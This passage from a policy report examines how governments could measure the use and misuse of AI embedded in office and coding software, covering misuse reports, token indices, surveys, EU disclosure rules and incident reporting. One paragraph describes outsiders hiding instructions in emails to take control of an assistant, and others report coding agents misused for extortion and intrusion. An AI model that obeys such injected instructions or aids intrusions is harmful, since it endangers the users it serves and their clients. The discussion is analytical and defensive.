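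Cyberattacks are still easier to track with outcome indicators than biological weapons are, because they happen often enough that a rise from 670 to 1,400 is visible within a year. The usual number of biological attacks is zero, so an outcome indicator would stay at zero until it was too late to help.

### What developers' misuse reports reveal

Developers can see some misuse directly, and several publish reports about accounts they have banned. In August 2025 Anthropic described one criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same agent against about 30 targets and had broken into a few. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024.

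Unlike any statistic, these reports show that a kind of misuse has happened, roughly who was behind it, and how much of the work AI did. One confirmed case refutes a claim that nobody can use a product in a certain way. The extortion case also shows why averages are a poor measure of misuse, since one customer among millions accounted for all 17 victims.

They can't provide a rate. A developer that hires more investigators will find more cases even if misuse is falling, and one that publishes nothing may have no misuse or no investigators. In principle, two independent lists of cases would allow an estimate of how many both had missed. Suppose a developer finds 20 abusive groups and outside security firms find 30, with 10 on both lists:

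estimated total = 20 × 30 / 10 = 60

The two lists contain 40 different groups, so about 20 would remain undetected. The estimate is probably too low, because careless attackers are more likely to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither. Security firms would also need to know which model each attacker had used, and they often don't.

Developers' reports leave out misuse of open-weight models that people run on their own machines. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a freely available AI tool with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the attacker ran that model on private machines, DeepSeek would have had no record of the attack. As open-weight models improve, the most capable attackers may move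 to them, and developers' reports could then show misuse falling while it rises elsewhere.

### Are embedded features too limited to matter?

There is a reasonable case for leaving embedded AI out of efforts to track dangerous capabilities. A button that summarises an email thread sends the model a fixed instruction and a few pages of text, and returns a paragraph. The user can't give the model tools or leave it running overnight. The vendor usually knows which account made the request, and often has a company's name and payment details. An attacker could get the same help with fewer restrictions from a chatbot, or from a downloaded model that keeps no records. On this view, Gmail's writing tool adds nothing to the risk, even though Gmail has 3 billion users.

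This argument is convincing for summaries and autocomplete, but less so for agents in office suites and code editors, which can read a user's files, run programs and carry out long jobs. Both of Anthropic's cases from 2025 involved a coding agent rather than a chat window. A general-purpose coding agent needs to run code and use a network to do its job well, so a vendor can't remove those abilities without ruining the product.

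An agent can also endanger the person it works for. If the accounting firm's assistant reads incoming email and can open client files, an outsider could try to control it by hiding instructions in a message. The *International AI Safety Report* says that models have become better at resisting such attacks, but that sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. But an assistant that reads 100 messages a day from strangers gives outsiders many more than ten attempts. The number of users does matter for this risk, because every user is a possible victim, whereas few are possible attackers.

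How much an embedded product adds to the risk depends on what people could already get elsewhere. If its model is no better than the best open-weight one, it probably gives an attacker little extra help. The products to watch have a newest-generation model and weaker safeguards than the model developer's own service. An unannounced model change could suddenly put a product in that group. A tester could look for this without running dangerous tasks, by checking each month whether the product can run code, reach the internet or open files it couldn't open before, and whether it still asks for permission.

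### Does slow adoption leave time to prepare?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and diffusion, which happens only as fast as people and institutions can change their rules and ways of working. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations there demand evidence before they rely on a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society therefore has time to notice problems and adapt.

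They extend the argument to misuse. A model asked to draft a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put most of the defence downstream of the model, such as in email filters and the security of the systems that attackers target. They also expect AI to help defenders find flaws first, and think that attempts to keep models from malicious users will eventually fail. The economic evidence fits the first part of their argument well. Workers used generative AI during only 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, after more than three years of very fast progress.

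However, access spreads much faster than productive use. A vendor can switch on a feature for 100 million accounts in a week. In the first month, perhaps 1% of those users do serious work with it, so an economist would rightly call adoption slow. But if one account holder in a million would misuse it, 100 such people already have access. Unlike a hospital or a bank, they have no staff to retrain and no regulator to satisfy, and they can put up with a tool that fails nine times out of ten.

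Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an attacker with access to a capable model still has to get past real defences. The most capable models completed the simulated network attack in most attempts, but nobody was defending that network. This is a good reason not to predict damage from test scores. But the reply depends on defences that keep improving, and using AI for defence faces the same delays as any other productive use. A company has to buy the tool, trust it, and find someone to install the fixes it suggests. If that takes years, while an open-weight model matches the restricted ones in about six months, slow diffusion holds back defenders more than attackers.

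A measure of adoption could still be useful if it covered the right organizations. The share of hospitals and water companies that use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and how many days they take to install a fix, would show how much of those six months they put to use. The Census Bureau's list of business functions isn't detailed enough for this, because a firm that ticks "information technology" may be using AI to protect its network or to reset passwords.

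## What could governments collect or require?

Governments could learn more about embedded AI by collecting statistics on its use or by making companies disclose which models their products contain. Most American proposals are for statistics, because their sponsors want to know how AI affects jobs and growth. European law requires more disclosure, though mostly from one company to another.

### An index of tokens

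In a Brookings article, the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose a Generative AI Intensity Index. AI providers would report how many tokens their models process, convert them to a common unit called Normalized Token Equivalents, and break the totals down by customers' industry and region. Statisticians would combine these figures with worker surveys. *The U.S. Needs A Generative AI Intensity Index* (New, Meyjes and Carson, 2025), where the idea originated, suggests dividing the totals by the number of workers to compare industries of different sizes.

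Providers already count tokens to bill for them, so their customers wouldn't need to fill in a form or recognise their software as AI. The index would also distinguish a firm where three people try a chatbot from a law firm that runs thousands of contracts through a model. New and colleagues estimate that four companies account for about 86% of business use, so reports from those four could cover most of the market.

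The trouble is the unit. Suppose the invented accounting firm's assistant does 1,000 jobs a month, and a better model needs fewer tokens for each:

old model: 1,000 jobs × 10,000 tokens = 10 million tokens

new model: 1,000 jobs × 2,000 tokens = 2 million tokens

The firm's reading falls by 80% even though a more capable model is doing the same work. The error can also go the other way, because many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that used 50,000 tokens per job would raise the reading by 400%. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that business customers' ChatGPT messages grew eightfold in a year, while the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens through OpenAI's API grew 320-fold. The two figures cover different products, but they suggest how much measured growth could depend on what the index counts.

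New and colleagues want the index to adjust for such differences. In the example, statisticians could count each of the new model's tokens as five old ones, which would keep the reading at 10 million. But to confirm that ratio, someone has to run the same jobs on both models, and it may be two for letters and ten for tax questions. Even with the right ratio, the index would stay level and wouldn't show that the new model does the job better. Weighting tokens by their price would be easier, but the index would then measure spending.

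Token counts also change with management fashions. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes a period of unrestrained AI use by tech workers, known as "tokenmaxxing", after which companies such as Uber and Amazon limited use to reduce their bills. A token index would have recorded a boom and then a slowdown, regardless of how much useful work was done.

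Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest that if productivity jumps in an industry while its AI intensity climbs, technology is the likely cause. If AI use is heavy but productivity growth stays low, they suggest that GDP may not capture the benefits. Both readings treat heavy use as a sign that AI is helping, but heavy use with low productivity growth could also mean that people are wasting tokens.

### Whose tokens count?

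Embedded AI makes it hard to assign tokens to an industry, because the company that runs the model often sells to a software vendor and not to the final user. Suppose the accounting firm's office suite sends a million tokens to a rented model:

| Who reports | Software industry | Accountancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer only | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |
| Developer and vendor | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million |
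| Only the company that serves the final customer | 0 | 1 million | 1 million |

Only the last row is right, but it requires reports from every vendor that resells AI, not just from four large companies. New and colleagues acknowledge the risk of double counting and call for common rules on attribution.

Even a vendor that knows its customer may not know the customer's industry code. Goldschlag points out that the American codes apply to a single place of business, while a customer account may cover a whole company. A supermarket chain's shops, warehouses and head office could all share one account. He thinks AI companies probably can't match accounts to codes alone, and he proposes that they share customer data with statistical agencies, which hold confidential records on nearly every employer.

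The index would also miss models that run on users' own machines, such as the one in Chrome, and downloaded models that companies run themselves. A firm that moved its AI work from a cloud service to its own computers would seem to have stopped using AI. New and colleagues suggest filling the gap with voluntary reports, light telemetry or estimates based on computing power, all of which would be less reliable than billing records.

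Commercial secrecy limits how much detail agencies could publish. If only two AI companies served hospitals in a small state, each could work out its rival's token count by subtracting its own from the published total. Agencies normally withhold such figures. Goldschlag reports that about 28% of state-level observations in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey are missing for confidentiality reasons. An index by industry and region would probably have similar gaps.

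### Linking surveys to wage records

Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations, most of which build on surveys and records that American agencies already have. One is to ask firms detailed questions about AI every year. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey reaches between 300,000 and 850,000 firms, but it covers AI only in some years and its results come late. The 2023 survey covered AI use from 2020 to 2022, and its results came out in autumn 2024. Yearly questions on how intensively firms use AI would be more informative than another estimate of the share that use it at all, provided the Bureau didn't keep changing the wording, as it did in 2025 and 2026.

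A more ambitious recommendation is to link firms' answers about AI use to employment records. American employers send wage records to state agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau turns them into a dataset that connects workers to employers, as Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. If the firms' answers were added to that dataset, researchers could compare hiring and departures at firms that use AI with those at firms that don't, instead of guessing from exposure scores.

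Most of the wage records don't list occupations, so nobody can use them to check whether a firm is hiring fewer junior accountants. Goldschlag would take occupations from tax returns or have states collect them, as Washington state has begun to do. He would also add the national directory of new hires, which employers report to within 20 days, because the existing statistics from wage records come out about nine months late.

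Embedded AI would still weaken the comparison. Suppose AI reduces junior hiring by 10% at every firm that uses it, and 40% of the firms that answer no have AI in their software without knowing it. If hiring would otherwise have been 100:

firms that answer yes: 90

firms that answer no: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 100 = 96

The measured gap is 6, not 10. The firms that answer yes may also have been growing faster before they adopted AI, so researchers would need to compare each firm with its own past as well.

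Goldschlag also suggests using the monthly survey of job openings and labour turnover to ask employers how many hires and departures were due to AI. He expects the answers to become less useful over time, because a firm that has used AI for years will have changed much else too. If a vendor switched on an AI feature by default, a manager might be unable to answer even at first.

### What American agencies have done

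The Census Bureau has begun to ask firms how much they spend on AI. *AIES Supporting Statement A*, its request for approval of the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, says the Bureau wants to measure this spending for the first time, using data for 2025. Collection began on 30 March 2026, and the Bureau plans to publish the results in May 2027. Firms in the sample are legally required to answer, unlike those that receive the Bureau's two-weekly questionnaire.

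An extra question would add a modest cost. The Bureau expected 305,340 respondents to spend an average of two and a quarter hours on the survey, costing them $29.8 million in total, or about $43 an hour. If the AI question takes each respondent two minutes, it adds about 10,000 hours, worth roughly $440,000. The government itself spends $31 million a year on the whole survey.

The same revision removed a question about capital spending on software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) supported the modernisation but recommended basic coverage of AI investment. According to the Census Bureau, the foundation also asked it to keep the software question, and the chief economist of the Bureau of Economic Analysis urged it to keep everything it planned to drop. The Census Bureau went ahead with the cuts to shorten the form.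 The first figures on AI spending will therefore have no matching figure for software investment.

Bundled features are a bigger problem for this question. The accounting firm's $12,000 software bill doesn't list a separate price for the assistant, so one bookkeeper would report no AI spending and another might report all $12,000. Both answers would stay the same when the model changed.

The Labor Department has been slower with its AI Workforce Research Hub, which the government's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025. The hub will combine public and private data on AI adoption, productivity, and demand for jobs and skills, according to the Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub*. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported in April that the hub would open in "the coming months", and CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New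 Economic Data Insights* (2026) gave the same forecast in June.

Some of the private data may come from agreements the department has signed with technology companies. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that the acting labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies and promised to publish the findings. He said the government "does not have the data". The agreements are a step towards the data sharing that Goldschlag recommends, but he wants more than summaries. He proposes matching AI companies' customers to employment records, under the laws that protect statistical data.

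Members of Congress have introduced several bills with similar aims:

- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would set up the research hub in law, add AI questions to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). A Senate subcommittee discussed it in July 2026.
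- The Workforce Transparency Act would let companies send the Labor Department data on which tasks people use AI for, where, and how this changes. Sen. Warner's office's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026) says that they could include up to two years of past data. The bill went to a Senate committee on 30 April 2026.
- The AI DATA Act would update existing labour surveys, including the one on job openings, so that they help to track AI's effects, according to Sen. Kelly's office (2026).
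- The AWARE Act, a House bill, would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to compile figures on AI use at work, as Traders Union reports.

Voluntary data can be biased because companies choose whether to take part. Suppose ten AI companies have equal numbers of users. At five of them, 60% of use replaces a person's work, and at the other five, 20% does. The true average is 40%, but if only the five with the lower share send data, the published figure will be 20%. A legal duty to report would remove that bias, but companies would resist it more.

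### Changing the national accounts

Makridis and Brynjolfsson also propose slower reforms to the accounts from which statisticians calculate GDP. The accounts would list chips, data centres and other AI investment separately, instead of including them in wider categories. They would treat AI as a service that businesses buy to produce other things, like legal advice. An insurance company's claims model would then appear as an input to insurance, even if the company had built the model itself. For bundled features, statisticians would have to decide how much of a subscription pays for AI, which raises the same problem as adjusting software prices for quality.

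Their third proposal is to measure tasks as well as jobs, for example by having time-use surveys record how long people spend on work with and without AI. This is promising for embedded AI because someone can notice that a monthly report takes less time without knowing why. The surveys would need large samples to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects how long a report takes.

The fourth is a separate account for unpaid work at home. Existing accounts of this kind value housework by the hours people put in, and the economist Diane Coyle has pointed out that this method fails when a machine replaces those hours. If a family spends two hours a month on its budget and the account values that time at $20 an hour, it records $40 of output. If an AI assistant halves the time, the account records $20, although the family has the same budget and an extra hour. Makridis and Brynjolfsson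 would count the AI tool as household capital and measure its services directly.

They also want the accounts to include costs, such as security risks and lost privacy. That would make the accounts fairer, but these costs are at least as hard to price as the benefits.

### Which model is in the product?

The accounting firm could not learn from any of these statistics which model it is using. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates part of the necessary record by requiring companies that supply general-purpose models to give documentation to businesses that build on them, and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the required contents, including the model's intended tasks, release date, acceptable uses, input size and some information about its training data. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and suppliers of older ones have until 2 August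 2027 to comply. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The documentation goes to the software vendor, and Article 53 doesn't require the vendor to pass it on. Article 50, which applies from 2 August 2026, covers what users must be told. People must be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that machines can detect, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market more time. Tools that assist with standard editing are exempt from marking, so much of a writing assistant's output may be unmarked. Neither article requires the vendor of an ordinary office assistant to name the model or announce a new one.

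European privacy law comes closer in one respect. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes data for a customer under a general authorisation must announce any new subcontractor and give the customer a chance to object. A vendor must therefore tell the accounting firm if it starts sending the firm's letters to a different AI company, but the rule doesn't apply if it switches to a much stronger model from the same company.

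A software inventory, known as a software bill of materials, could fill that gap. It lists a program's components and their versions so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An entry for an AI feature could give the model's name, version and developer, where it runs, and the date it went into service. If Cursor had published an inventory that traced its own-brand model back to Moonshot's original, nobody would have needed to work out the model's origin independently. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to keep an inventory from 11 December 2027, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to list AI models or make them publish the inventory.

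An inventory records what is in a product but doesn't alert anybody when an entry changes. A rule requiring vendors to give notice of material changes would, but it has to define "material." It should compare each version's score on a fixed set of tasks with the score of the last version customers were notified about. If it compared only consecutive versions, with a threshold of five points, a vendor could raise the score by twelve points in three four-point changes and never send a notice. The rule should also cover new powers, such as permission to run code. Emails to every user would soon go unread, since Copilot alone gets a new model every few weeks. A public, machine-readable log would serve researchers better, and if the vendor also kept the old model available for a month, researchers could test both versions.

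### Incident reports

Besides notices that a product has changed, governments can require incident reports when something goes wrong. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay.

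These duties fall on whoever develops the model. An office-suite vendor that rents a model may be the first to notice an attack through its product. But the developer has to report the attack, and may see only requests from the vendor's account. The Cyber Resilience Act is better suited to embedded AI because it applies to the maker of the product. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had 24 hours to give a first warning after they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their software. But the report concerns the flaw and need not mention AI.

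The number of incident reports would be a poor measure of how much misuse there is, as with the misuse reports that developers already publish.

### Privacy, small vendors and gaming

Privacy is the most common objection to collecting usage data, and it is stronger when the data are more detailed. A count of tasks at the only accountancy firm in a small town reveals a good deal about that firm, whereas a count of tokens used by all American accountants reveals nothing about any one of them. The sponsors of the Workforce Transparency Act want companies to remove identities and combine records before submitting them, according to Sen. Budd's office (2026). That would protect people but prevent the matching Goldschlag wants, which requires the names of businesses. He would let statistical agencies see those names and publish only totals. Model-change notices avoid this conflict because they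 contain no information about users.

Small vendors would find disclosure harder than Microsoft does. A company with three programmers may not have anyone to write documentation, and it may not know when its supplier updates a model. Exempting small companies would leave some capable software unreported, since a tiny vendor can rent the same model as a large one. It would take less work to have the model's developer attach a model name and version to every answer, in a standard format that the vendor's software could pass on automatically. The vendor would still have to report its own changes, such as new tools or weaker filters.

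Companies can also game any published number. Axios (2026) reports that Salesforce, which sells business software, calls raw token counts a vanity metric and has proposed counting "agentic work units" instead. Salesforce wants its unit to reflect business results, but it also sells the products that would be counted, and a vendor could presumably split one job into several units. The usual remedy is to publish a metric without attaching rewards to it, but that may be hard to maintain. Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest using their index to judge whether a tax credit for AI adoption had worked, which would give companies that benefit from the credit a reason to use more tokens. A log of model changes is harder to inflate, though a vendor might describe a minor update as a major one for publicity.

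### What would have registered month 7?

The table below applies each proposal to month 7 at the accounting firm, when the stronger model doubles the time saved but the number of users and the bill stay the same.

| Proposal | Who does most of the work | What it would record in month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Token index | AI companies and software vendors | A rise, a fall or no change, depending on tokens per job |
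| Yearly AI questions | Employers | The same answers, unless staff notice how much more time they save |
| AI spending question | Employers | No change |
| Survey linked to wage records | Statistical agencies | No change, unless the firm hires or cuts staff |
| Customer data from AI companies | AI companies and agencies | No change, unless the data include model versions |
| EU documentation for vendors | Model developers | A new model, but only the vendor would know |
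| Public software inventory | Software vendors | A new model name, once the vendor updates the list |
| Model-change notice | Software vendors | The date of the change |
| Incident report | Model developers | Nothing |

The firm could reliably learn that the model had changed only from a public inventory or a notice, and neither would show that the new model saved twice as much time. But with a month's warning, the firm could run its test tasks on the old and new models and time its staff as they finished the drafts. Government statisticians could do the same for a few dozen widely used products. They would need to buy ordinary accounts, write new tasks regularly and have the legal right to publish the results.
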